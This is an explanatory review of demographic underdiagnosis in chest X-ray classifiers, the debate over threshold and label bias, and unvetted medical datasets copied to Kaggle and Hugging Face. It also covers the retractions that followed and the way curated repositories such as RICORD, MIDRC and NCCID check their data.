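Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues studied which patients a model would wrongly classify as healthy. They trained a standard network on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 separately, and on all 707,626 images together. (They report 129,819 patients for the merged set, but this count omits the ChestX-ray14 patients, who bring the total to 160,624.) For each dataset, they chose one threshold for all patients and measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is how often the model predicted "no finding" for patients who had a disease label.

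In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. CheXpert and the merged set also had higher rates for women and younger patients. In ChestX-ray14, the highest rates were for men and patients over 80, although very few patients in that test were over 80.

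Groups with a high underdiagnosis rate usually had a low rate of the opposite error, in which the model reports disease in a patient labelled "no finding". Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random mistakes would raise both rates, so the model must be selectively classifying patients in these groups as healthy. They fear that hospitals using such a model to decide whom to see first would delay care for people who already receive worse care.

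They also found that the missed patients had a different mix of diseases, with more lung lesions and fewer pleural effusions than sick patients in general. A group could therefore have a higher underdiagnosis rate partly because its diseases are harder to see.

### The objection from dataset bias

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the experiment cannot distinguish a biased model from a biased dataset, though they do not claim that the models are fair. They first argue that groups differ in age and health, so a single threshold will produce different error rates even if the model reads everyone's images equally well. In CheXpert, 9% of Black women over 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 21% of those under 40. For white women, the figures are 7% and 15%.

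In an invented example, X-rays look clear for 10% of patients with disease, doubtful for 30% and abnormal for 60%. For patients without disease, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. These shares are the same for older and younger women. The model correctly estimates each patient's chance of having no disease and labels the X-ray "no finding" when that chance is at least 0.2.

| | Older women | Younger women |
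|---|---|---|
| Truly without disease | 9% | 21% |
| Model's score for a clear image | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Model's score for a doubtful image | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Model's score for an abnormal image | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Sick patients told "no finding" | 10% | 40% |
| Healthy patients flagged as sick | 40% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.825 | 0.825 |

The model ranks patients equally well in both groups, but it misses disease four times as often in sick younger women as in sick patients from the other group. It also produces fewer false positives among younger women. Using the same threshold for both groups is enough to produce this pattern, which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took as a sign of selective underdiagnosis.

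Bernhardt and colleagues' other main point is that if doctors wrongly reported some of a group's sick patients as healthy, a model that detects those patients scores worse than one that also misses them. The labelling software's mistakes have the same effect. Because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each dataset at random, the test labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels. Attributing a gap to the model requires assuming that the test labels are right. But then the training labels are right too, and cannot have caused the model to underdiagnose.

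Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) made a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms*. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered both critiques in a joint reply in *Nature Medicine*. They had already addressed several of the points in their original paper, where they acknowledged that the labels may contain the doctors' bias and argued that this was concerning because a model could amplify it. They also argued that a group is still disadvantaged if a model misses more of its sick members, whatever the reason.

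They reject setting a separate threshold for each group as a general solution. The number of thresholds multiplies with every added characteristic, small groups have too few patients for a reliable one, and people do not always report their race consistently. Lowering a group's underdiagnosis rate this way can also produce many more false alarms.

The exchange shows that these error rates alone cannot identify the cause of the gaps. The gaps still matter for deployment, because a hospital that used the same model and threshold on similar patients would miss more labelled disease in some groups than in others. But to fix the problem, the hospital would need to know whether to change the threshold, retrain the model or correct the labels.

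### Later tests of the threshold explanation

Later studies support the threshold explanation for differences between racial groups. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) found that, at a fixed threshold, a model trained on MIMIC-CXR underdiagnosed Black patients more often than white patients. It found no significant difference between the two groups in AUROC or in how well the model's probabilities matched the labels. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker et al., 2021) resampled the test patients to balance race, age and disease rates, which reduced some of the differences in error rates. Lotter reduced an underdiagnosis gap by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view.

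*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, August 2026) reports the largest test. The team built 117 chest X-ray models by combining nine publicly available encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) with simple classifiers for 13 findings. They compared racial groups separately within MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, so a difference between the hospitals could not be mistaken for a difference between races.

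No model had a significant racial difference in AUROC at either hospital. But at one hospital, the false-positive rate differed significantly between racial groups for 107 of the 117 models, typically by 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, 54 models had a significant difference, typically of 6 per 100. The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, as in the invented example. The result was the same for another 299 models, including some whose encoders the team had trained on equal numbers of patients from each racial group.

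This is good evidence that the threshold accounts for much of the racial gap, but it does not show that models rank every group equally well. In small groups, an AUROC is harder to estimate precisely than a false-positive rate because it depends on the scarce positive cases, not only on the far more numerous negatives. The test data had only 325 Asian patients from Boston and 515 Black patients from Stanford, so a moderate difference in AUROC could have gone undetected. The labels were also mined from reports and may be less accurate for some groups.

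### New hospitals and newer models

A correction that works at one hospital may fail at another. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new datasets. The study covered skin and eye images as well as X-rays. The invented example suggests one reason. A threshold that evens out errors between younger and older women depends on how common disease is in each group, which varies between hospitals.

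Models trained on images paired with whole reports, rather than extracted labels, have similar gaps. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested such a model on MIMIC-CXR. Its underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. The 2024 preprint also reports higher rates for Black women. Groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, so the threshold may again explain part of the gap.

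### Datasets that do not describe their patients

Researchers can only compare patient groups if datasets describe the patients. Alderman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 192 datasets used to develop AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Only 48% recorded the patients' country, and 43% recorded age. Fewer than a quarter included sex, gender, race or ethnicity. Many also lacked information on labelling, ethical review or consent, and some contained undisclosed old X-rays of children.

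A reviewer without medical training could have noticed that a dataset had no column for age or sex and asked for one before release. This supports the weak version of the claim about unreviewed release, at least for hospital datasets whose makers had the information. Makers of case collections often could not supply it because the original publication had left it out.

Commercial products have a similar problem. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, cites a review covering about a decade in which fewer than 30% of authorised AI devices disclosed the demographics of their training data.

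### Demographic detail and privacy

The details that help researchers test a model for unequal errors can also help someone identify a patient. Lotfinia and colleagues' test data included 552 Hispanic patients, all from Boston. Dividing them by sex, four age bands and three types of insurance gives 24 groups with an average of 23 people. Some groups will have only one or two, and a neighbour or employer who knew that such a person had been to the hospital might be able to pick out their record. Groups this small are also of little use for testing, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out any group with 15 or fewer members.

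Omitting race from a dataset protects privacy somewhat, but a model can still use race because networks can detect it from the X-ray. The omission mainly prevents outsiders from checking whether the model performs worse for some groups.

The MIMIC-CXR download does not include race or insurance, but approved users can get both by matching patient numbers with MIMIC-IV, a separate database of hospital records with similar access rules. About 100,000 X-rays still lack this information because the hospital recorded it only for patients admitted to intensive care.

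The arrangement is also easy to overlook. In 2020, Larrazabal and colleagues listed MIMIC-CXR among datasets that lack the patients' sex. Rafferty and Rajan left it out of their subgroup analysis in 2025 because they thought it had no data on age or sex, although Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had published results by age and sex for it four years earlier. A prominent note on the download page would have helped.

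Dataset creators who cannot release such details for each patient can still publish a table of the number of patients in each group, with the smallest groups merged. Users could then at least see which groups are missing, which is one aim of STANDING Together, a set of recommendations for documenting health datasets.

### Why more patients do not correct the labels

Adding patients from a group gives a model more examples, but it does not make their labels more accurate. Suppose the labels miss 10% of cases of a disease in men and 30% in women, and never mark a healthy person as sick. A network trained on unlimited data learns how often similar images have the label:

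learned probability = true probability × (1 − share of cases that the labels miss)

For an image with a 60% chance of showing the disease, the network would learn to predict 0.54 for a man and 0.42 for a woman. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag the man but not the woman. Doubling the number of women in the training data would make the 0.42 more precise but no closer to 0.60. This assumes that the network can tell men from women and that the labels miss cases at random within each sex.

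A lower threshold for women would fix this example, but choosing it requires knowing how many cases the labels miss. A test on held-out images from the same dataset would not reveal this number, because their labels miss the same share of cases. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore consider relabelling the most effective remedy for such errors, and perhaps the only one.

Little is known about how often labels in public chest datasets are less accurate for some patient groups than for others. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that nobody had compared the accuracy of the labelling software between groups. The two audits by radiologists did not break down their results by group, and their samples were too small to do so. For each label, a team would need about 300 images of each sex to have a good chance of detecting that the label is right 80% of the time for men and 70% for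 women. For the 14 labels in ChestX-ray14, that comes to 8,400 images, or 140 hours of a radiologist's time at one minute per image, whereas finding the emphysema error took 50 images.

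## Copies of medical datasets on Kaggle and Hugging Face

Even if a dataset's creators record each patient's number, age and sex, this information can disappear when someone else copies it. Much of the copying happens on Kaggle, where the merged COVID-19 collections also circulated, and on Hugging Face, a similar site for sharing models and data. Medical imaging researchers rely heavily on such sites. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, which covers 213 studies, datasets hosted on Kaggle were the most common source, at about 30.5%. Another 16 studies did not specify their dataset.

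### What the platforms check

Kaggle started in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017. Kaggle had 28.5 million registered users by the end of 2025, according to *From PhysioNet to foundation models*. It hosts more than 550,000 datasets, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*.

The person who uploads a dataset also describes it. A Kaggle spokesperson said that the company relies on users to report where data come from, according to *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, an article by Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retracted research. Kaggle also reviews user complaints every day and removes datasets that break its guidelines, for example by infringing copyright. Neither step requires anyone with medical training to look at the images.

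Kaggle does calculate a usability score for each dataset, which affects its place in search results and can earn it the tag "well-documented". Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues list the 11 items behind the score:

- **Completeness:** subtitle, tag, description and cover image
- **Credibility:** provenance, a public notebook (a page of working code) and update frequency
- **Compatibility:** licence, file format, file description and column description

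None of these items covers label accuracy or whether a user can tell which images belong to the same patient. The provenance entry can be as vague as "uses internet sources", and a dataset can score highly even if its update frequency is "never". Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found problems even in datasets with a perfect score.

Hugging Face has a more thorough documentation template, but uploaders do not have to fill it in. The team found a copy of MIMIC-CXR there with no documentation or reference, and datasets on Alzheimer's disease and skin cancer with no stated source.

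This openness has advantages. Kaggle offers computing power to people who have none of their own. *From PhysioNet to foundation models* describes Kaggle users' contributions to a biomedical competition as extremely useful, even though many of the most active users had little medical knowledge. Some copies also improve on the original. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, for example, found versions of skin-image datasets on Hugging Face with added outlines of the affected area.

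### Counting the copies

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues traced 30 datasets, the ten most cited in each of three fields, ordinary images, text and medicine. The ten medical datasets include ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and two related collections of lung CT scans, LIDC-IDRI and LUNA. In October 2024 the team searched Kaggle for copies of the medical datasets and a few others.

| Dataset | Copies on Kaggle | Size of original | Total size of copies | Copies with a licence | Copies with any description |
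|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 47 | 42 GB | 655 GB | 28 | 46 |
| CheXpert | 47 | 440 GB | 342 GB | 9 | 5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 13 | 554 GB | 62 GB | 6 | 3 |
| LIDC-IDRI | 43 | 69 GB | 540 GB | 9 | 8 |
| LUNA | 46 | 67 GB | 586 GB | 9 | 5 |

*The last two columns convert the paper's percentages into counts.*

The team searched by name, and its count of copies includes merged datasets, a few trained models and some files that it could not identify. BraTS, a set of brain tumour scans, had the most entries in this search, with 383. A separate search found 640 entries related to ISIC, an archive of skin images. The ISIC entries took up 2.35 terabytes in total, while the original archive was 38 gigabytes.

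Among copies of the chest datasets, those of MIMIC-CXR are the most troubling. Any copy with patients' images probably breaks the agreement not to share the data, and lets people download it without the required training. The 13 copies average less than 5 gigabytes, so most must have left out images or shrunk them. Only three have any description, so users of the rest cannot learn from Kaggle what the uploader changed.

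Licences on copies are also unreliable. The six MIMIC-CXR copies that state a licence have four different types between them, although the original has only one. Some copies also have misleading names. A dataset called "ACDC lung" contains heart scans, apparently because two unrelated medical datasets share the abbreviation ACDC.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues chose datasets for their popularity, so the counts do not describe a typical medical dataset. They did not measure how many papers used a copy instead of the original, and they did not ask Kaggle or Hugging Face for their views.

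### One patient in both training and test

A copy often keeps only the images and labels needed to train a model. Without patient IDs, a researcher can only split the data by image, not by patient.

Suppose a patient has *n* images, and the researcher randomly puts 80% of all images into training and 20% into testing. If one of the patient's images is in the test set, each of the others has a 20% chance of being there too. The chance that at least one is in the training set is therefore

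1 − 0.2^(n − 1)

| Images of the patient | Chance that the patient is in both parts | Chance that a test image has a companion in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 32% | 80% |
| 3 | 48% | 96% |
| 5 | 67% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 89% | over 99.9% |

ChestX-ray14 has about 27 patients for every 100 images, so at most 27% of its images can come from patients with a single image. Patients with more than ten examinations account for 45% of the images, and a test image of one of these patients would almost certainly have another image of the same patient in the training set. These figures imply that at least two thirds of the test images would show a patient who also appears in the training set.

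Having the same patient's images in both the training and test sets raises a model's score when those images tend to have the same label. If a model is trained on nine of a woman's X-rays, all positive for an enlarged heart, it can recognise her ribs in a tenth and predict the label without assessing the size of her heart. The researcher would see a good result and no sign of the problem until the model was tested at another hospital, on patients whose images were not in the training set.

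Patient IDs are more common in the original datasets than in the copies. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found them clearly documented for six of the ten medical datasets. *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a pilot of TRAM-AI, a checklist by 33 experts for judging whether public imaging data are usable. In the pilot, nine of ten datasets linked images to patients, but only three had standard markers separating training images from test images. The missing markers matter less, because researchers with patient IDs can make a sound split themselves, though their results will be harder to compare with other people's.

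Users usually have to download a copy and open its files to find out whether it has kept the patient IDs. A platform could make this easier by asking everyone who uploads medical images to name the column that identifies the patient, or to state that there is none.

### Labels that the original never had

People who copy datasets can also add information. Since 2023, more than a dozen papers have described models that predict blood type from fingerprints, according to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026). The papers used several Kaggle datasets of fingerprints labelled with blood types. Researchers in Australia say the fingerprints all appear to come from one older collection, which has no information on blood type.

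In such a case, comparing the copy with its source would expose the false labels, but looking at the images would not, because the images are genuine. The same could happen to chest X-rays if someone copied ChestX-ray14 and attached a diagnosis that NIH never recorded. A radiologist might not notice if the new label were plausible.

### Two tables of patients from nowhere

The best evidence that unverified public data can move towards use in patient care comes from tables rather than images. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), was looking for data on clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of a disease. He found two popular Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, but could not find out where either came from. Each is a table of patients, and the stroke dataset has columns such as body-mass index and smoking status.

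In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) searched the tables for patterns that would be unlikely in real patient data. They also checked the documentation against nine items from the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a 27-item checklist for papers that report prediction models. The nine items cover the origin of the data, including when, where, why and how they were collected. Both datasets scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026).

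Retraction Watch reports that the tables contained thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values. Duplicates alone would not prove fabrication, because two people can have the same age, sex and rounded measurements. The lack of missing values is a better clue, since hospital records nearly always have gaps. Gibson and colleagues could not verify the authenticity of either dataset. This does not show that someone invented the data, but it is enough to make the tables unsuitable for medical research.

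The team then searched for papers that had used the tables and found 125 studies of prediction models (124 in the earlier preprint), from 32 countries. Eighty-six review articles had cited the models. Adrian Barnett, the statistician who supervises Gibson, compares this to laundering, because few readers of a review go back to check the original data.

Some papers named a source for the stroke data. Two cited clinics in Bangladesh, one cited clinical volunteers, and one cited health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. At most one of these accounts can be right. One paper stated that the source was unknown but still made clinical recommendations.

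Gibson and Barnett raised the problem on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers. Naeem Ramzan, the corresponding author of one of the papers, replied by listing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset, which he argued showed that it was a commonly accepted resource. *Scientific Reports* retracted his paper in April 2026 because the authors could not provide information on the data's origin or accuracy. By 10 July, journals had retracted seven articles that used the tables, or about 6% of the 125 if all seven are among them.

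The argument from popularity has since become circular. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* describes a preprint from early July that defends the stroke table as widely adopted, with more than 100 articles using it. That number comes from Gibson and Barnett's work on why nobody should use the table.

*Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* is more careful with a different public dataset of 1,000 records. The paper states that it is unclear whether the records are real, partly synthetic or entirely synthetic, and uses them only to compare methods. Kaggle similarly calls synthetic data legitimate for benchmarking and development but not as primary evidence for medical decisions. This position makes sense if users know that data may be synthetic. Many researchers who used the stroke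 and diabetes tables evidently did not know or did not say so, because 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations.

### How close the models came to patients

Gibson and colleagues found evidence of clinical use for three of the models. Retraction Watch describes three cases, presumably the same ones. One article says a hospital in Indonesia would use the model it describes, another says its model had diagnosed a stroke, and a third says its authors were deploying their model in a local heart clinic.

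All of this evidence is self-reported, and authors who did not check where their data came from may also have exaggerated their model's progress. The Indonesian case is only a plan. None of the accounts describes an effect on a patient.

The patent, held by the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California, is weaker evidence. It cites one of the models, but patents often cite papers as background, so the citation does not show that the device uses the model or that anyone has built the device.

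The team found 11 more models with a computer or phone interface. Two of these, both stroke calculators, were still open to the public in July 2026, according to The Medical Republic. These may be the more worrying cases, since anyone can type in their details and get a reassuring answer that isn't based on real patients' data. No policy document cited any of the studies.

The findings show that data of unknown origin passed peer review more than a hundred times and reached tools that patients could use. They do not document an injury, and they cannot show how common the problem is because Gibson and colleagues chose two datasets that already looked suspicious.

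The share of stroke and diabetes models that reached clinics is weak evidence of how many chest X-ray models have. An X-ray copied from ChestX-ray14 shows a real patient at a known hospital, even if its label is wrong. A stroke calculator needs only a web form and a few numbers, but a chest X-ray model has to receive images from a hospital's system. That requirement probably keeps most amateur X-ray models away from patients. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also think commercial products are unlikely to rely on public images alone.

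The publication process has the same weaknesses for X-rays as for tables, though. Kaggle applies the same rules to both, and a journal that does not check where a table came from may not check the source of a folder of X-rays either.

### Photographs used as medical images

Two recent cases involve images, although these are ordinary photographs. In the first, a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces in 2019 and uploaded them to Kaggle. Half had the label "autistic", mostly because they came from websites about autism. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* reports that at least 90 publications cite some version of the collection.

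Nobody had confirmed which children were autistic, and their families probably had not agreed to let the pictures be used in research. When a Kaggle user objected, Piosenka replied that the images were already public and that he was trying to help with early diagnosis.

Unlike the stroke and diabetes tables, this collection came with a description of how its maker had assembled it. Anyone who read that description could have seen that the labels were worthless. Requiring documentation would not have been enough, because someone with relevant knowledge also had to read it and have the power to refuse the upload.

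Kaggle removed the collection by May 2022 for violating its terms of service, but researchers could still get at least three other copies. Piosenka put the files on Google Drive, and two other users had copies on Kaggle. Those disappeared only after The Transmitter contacted Google in late 2025.

Springer Nature began retracting papers in November 2025 and planned to retract 38. It had finished nearly all of these retractions by March 2026, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers put warnings on 25 articles, and Elsevier and PLOS retracted others. Dozens of papers still had no notice.

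Dominy (2026), in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), credits an attentive reviewer with exposing the problem. *The Transmitter* reports instead that Springer Nature was about to investigate one paper when a computer scientist, Guillaume Cabanac, reported another for its odd phrasing, a possible sign of machine-written text. Both papers turned out to use the photographs. If this account is right, luck played a large part in the discovery.

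Dominy suggests a register of validated datasets and a certificate that authors would need before a journal considered their paper. Felix Ritchie, who developed a framework for judging the safe use of data, supports the idea. The scheme would give researchers a strong reason to check their sources, and it would also cover copies on other sites, which removing a dataset from Kaggle does not. Dominy also proposes protecting the stored data with blockchain, a tamper-resistant record. This could show whether anyone had altered a file, but not whether its labels were originally correct.

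The second case is a collection of face images supposedly showing people who had had a stroke. Barnett found two pictures of Sylvester Stallone in it, one of them as Rambo, along with pictures of George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig. Many of the other pictures showed children or people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by stroke. The uploader described the set as 1,024 images of "different patients" for educational purposes, although many appeared more than once.

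A paper in *Scientific Reports* used the collection to train a model for detecting strokes in real time. The journal retracted the paper on 29 June 2026. At least two other papers published this year also use the images.

Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was nonsense, but Kaggle did not remove it. He then traced four of its pictures to a Canadian dental journal, which complained about copyright, and by July Kaggle had removed the dataset. Its page now shows an error message that gives no reason for the removal, so a researcher who has already downloaded the files would not learn from it that anything was wrong with them.

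Both collections strongly support the weak version of the claim about unreviewed release. A reviewer could have found the problems in the stroke images by looking at them for five minutes, and the maker of the autism collection had described its main fault himself. The collections also clearly harmed research, since publishers have had to withdraw dozens of papers. It is not known whether either collection led to a wrong diagnosis.

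### Why chest X-ray papers have largely escaped

None of the retractions described by QUT, The Transmitter, Medical Brief or Retraction Watch involves a chest X-ray paper, even though faults in chest datasets have damaged many results.

The journals acted because authors could not show where their data came from, because nobody had confirmed the diagnoses, or because the people in the pictures had not consented. A researcher who used ChestX-ray14 can name the hospital and the team that released the images. Wrong labels and chest drains make the results less reliable, but the data are still authentic. Journals do not normally retract a paper for using a standard dataset later found to be flawed.

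The reasons given for the stroke papers could still apply to some merged X-ray collections. If a collection consists of images from unnamed websites, its users cannot confirm the diagnoses or rule out duplicates. The absence of retractions is therefore weak evidence that papers using these collections are sound, since it may only mean that nobody has traced them as Gibson and colleagues traced the two tables.

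### What the platforms have changed

Kaggle and Hugging Face both support Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. It lets uploaders record more about their datasets, but in 2024 Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that many of the fields were empty.

Kaggle told Gibson in 2026 that it was working on ways to make synthetic data easier to recognise. It also said the stroke and diabetes tables did not violate its terms. The stroke table was still online in July. In its replies to Gibson and Retraction Watch, the company did not announce a requirement to prove where medical data come from.

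At half an hour each, checking all of Kaggle's 550,000 datasets would take 275,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work. But most of these datasets have nothing to do with medicine, and use is concentrated on a few. Two tables led to 125 papers, and one set of photographs to at least 90. A platform could review medical datasets once they passed a certain number of downloads and label the rest as unchecked. Some bad datasets would circulate before reaching the threshold, but far fewer papers would depend on them.

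Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues propose a similar division of labour. An administrator would check the licence, the permanent identifier and the completeness of the documentation when a medical dataset arrived, and a steward would monitor it afterwards. They want these to be permanent, paid jobs, because they doubt that volunteers could do the work.

The platforms' review workload would depend on how many of their medical datasets are bad, which nobody knows. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out. If it chooses them at random and 20 are unusable, the true share would probably be between 12% and 28%.

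## Repositories that check data before release

Kaggle and Hugging Face let users publish datasets without review, but some other repositories release a dataset only after their staff have checked it. A well-documented example in chest imaging is RICORD, which the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) built in 2020, while other groups were copying COVID-19 images from websites.

### How radiologists built RICORD

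Tsai, Simpson and colleagues (2021) describe the work in *The RSNA International COVID-19 Open Radiology Database (RICORD)*. For the X-rays it went as follows:

1. In April 2020 RSNA asked for COVID-19 images through an open survey and got more than 200 responses from 20 countries. For the first release it chose four sites in four countries, which had suitable images ready and already had data-sharing agreements with RSNA.
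2. Each site obtained approval from its ethics committee and signed an agreement confirming that it had the right to share the images.
3. The sites removed identifying details from their DICOM files with free software that RSNA had written for the purpose. It gave each patient one code number for all examinations, preserved the time between them, and replaced the hospital's name with another code. The patient's age, sex and type of COVID-19 test stayed with the images.
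4. The team drew about 1,000 X-rays at random from what the sites had sent.
5. Three radiologists with five to eight years' experience read every X-ray without seeing each other's answers. The label was whatever at least two of them chose. If all three differed, one of two senior chest radiologists decided.
6. The Cancer Imaging Archive, a US government repository, published the files.

The hospitals had established who had COVID-19 by a test or a clinical diagnosis, so the readers only had to judge whether each image looked typical of COVID-19 pneumonia, indeterminate, atypical or negative, and how much of the lungs the disease affected. A user can therefore tell an infected patient with clear lungs from one with visible pneumonia, which the merged COVID-19 datasets did not allow.

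RSNA published the first part, 120 CT scans of COVID-19 patients, on 18 December 2020, eight months after the survey and ten months after the Cohen collection appeared (RSNA, 2020). The X-rays and 120 CT scans of patients without COVID-19 followed. The X-ray set has 998 examinations of 361 patients (Imaging Data Commons, *Collection MIDRC-RICORD-1C*). Tsai and colleagues had more images but too few readers and too little time to label them.

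Every patient in the X-ray set had COVID-19. Tsai and colleagues wanted to release positive cases quickly, planned to add negative ones later, and pointed out that other public datasets already had X-rays of other conditions. They suggested that users also train on images from RSNA's 2018 pneumonia challenge. But COVIDx had used those images as controls, so anyone who followed this suggestion could recreate COVIDx's main fault, even though radiologists had labelled both sets.

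Users can also treat reviewed labels as a record of something the reviewers didn't assess. For the RICORD images, *Classification of the ICU Admission for COVID-19 Patients with Transfer Learning Models* labeled patients as admitted to intensive care if readers had graded their X-rays severe, and as not admitted otherwise. Severe pneumonia makes intensive care more likely, but a model trained on these labels learns to predict the readers' grade rather than admission.

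### Four kinds of review

A repository can check several things before release, and a dataset that passes one check can fail another:

- **Privacy and format:** whether anyone could identify a patient, and whether the files are complete and consistent
- **Label accuracy:** whether the labels match what the images show
- **Sampling:** whether the patients represent the people a model is meant for, and whether positive and negative cases come from the same places
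- **Documentation:** whether users can find out how the makers collected, processed and labelled the images

The table compares RICORD with four repositories. The Cancer Imaging Archive has published cancer images since 2010. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) is a larger American collection that RSNA and two other professional societies set up in August 2020. PhysioNet hosts many kinds of medical data, including MIMIC-CXR. The National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID) holds images from hospitals across the UK.

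| | Privacy and format | Label accuracy | Sampling | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RICORD | Shared software at every site | Three readers for each X-ray | Random draw within each site; positive X-rays only | Published paper |
| The Cancer Imaging Archive | Staff inspect every image and header | – | Advisers judge the dataset's value, not its mix of patients | Favours proposals that include clinical data or labels |
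| MIDRC | Quality check on arrival | Several readers for some test sets | Balances open and withheld data; studies who is missing | Converts records to one common format |
| PhysioNet | Editors require removal of identifiers | Makers must explain their labels | Makers must state who was included | Editors check it against a list |
| NCCID | De-identified DICOM files | Test result for each patient | Compared with UK COVID-19 statistics | Published paper on gaps in the data |

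*A dash means that the repository describes no such check.*

Privacy gets the most consistent attention, as it did with the four large datasets. Only RICORD had several people read every X-ray before release.

### Checking privacy and format

The Cancer Imaging Archive's workflow, as described before October 2019, includes a thorough privacy check. Someone looks at every image for names or dates printed in the picture. Staff then use software to list all the header fields in the collection, including private ones that scanner manufacturers define for themselves. Private fields are hard to screen because the same field can hold a physical setting on one manufacturer's scanner and a patient's details on another's. Staff write a script that deletes the identifying fields, run it on a copy of the images and check the result. If any identifying information remains, they correct the script and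 start again from the originals.

The archive keeps scanner details where it can do so safely, so users can check whether the scanner varies with the disease. Users of ChestX-ray14 cannot make that check. The archive's reviewers are only required to check for identifying details, but since they open every image anyway, they could also look for a child's image in an adult dataset or an image with inverted greyscale.

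Even this much checking misses some faults. In one of the archive's older collections, with more than 1,000 patients, a de-identification error gave the slices of many scans inconsistent reference numbers, so some software could not assemble the slices into three-dimensional images. The collection had been public for years before users reported the problem.

Dataset makers can do a visual check themselves. Before releasing *POLCOVID*, a Polish collection of COVID-19 X-rays, its creators looked at every image and removed side views, images that cut off part of the lungs, and incorrectly saved files.

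### Checking labels

RICORD's method works for a thousand images but would be hard to extend to a hundred thousand. Reading each of its 998 X-rays three times makes about 3,000 readings, which take 50 hours at one minute each. The same procedure for ChestX-ray14 would take 336,000 readings, or nearly three years of full-time work for one radiologist.

MIDRC labels its test images most carefully. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* describes a contest in which teams graded the severity of COVID-19 on portable X-rays. One person labelled each of the 2,079 training images, and three people labelled each of the 1,267 validation and test images. This is sensible because errors do more harm in test labels than in training labels.

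The annotators also rejected 47 of the initial 3,393 images (1.4%) for poor quality, although MIDRC had already checked image quality when the images arrived. Some of the 47 may have been good enough for other purposes, but MIDRC's check was evidently not enough to determine whether each image was fit for this one.

PhysioNet asks for less. It requires dataset makers to state how many people annotated the data, what instructions the annotators had and how they resolved disagreements, but its editors do not undertake to relabel the images. Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists rejected many of MIMIC-CXR's labels, even though it has the best documentation of the four large datasets.

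NCCID takes its labels from laboratory tests. According to *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the database gives the date and result of each patient's COVID-19 test and the date of each X-ray, so users can decide how close together the test and X-ray must be. A swab shows whether the patient was infected, but not whether the lungs looked abnormal that day.

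### Checking who is in the data

NCCID avoided the worst fault of the merged COVID-19 datasets by collecting data on positive and negative patients from the same hospitals. According to *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability of the NCCID*, the hospitals supplied data on every patient who had tested positive and a random sample of those who had tested negative, with roughly equal numbers of each during the first two waves.

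The NCCID team then compared the database's patients with UK statistics on COVID-19. *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* reports a good match for some characteristics, such as sex, and room for improvement in others. The team also published figures on how complete the clinical records were. The data did not have to be perfect for the team to run these checks and share the results with users.

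MIDRC withholds about 20% of its patients from the public so that developers can have a model tested on images they could not have downloaded. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. When a batch arrives, software first finds patients already in the collection and puts their new images with their old ones, so that nobody is in both the public and withheld parts. It then groups the remaining patients by hospital, type of scan, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex and ethnicity. Within each combination of these, it randomly assigns about 80% of patients to the public part and 20% to the withheld part.

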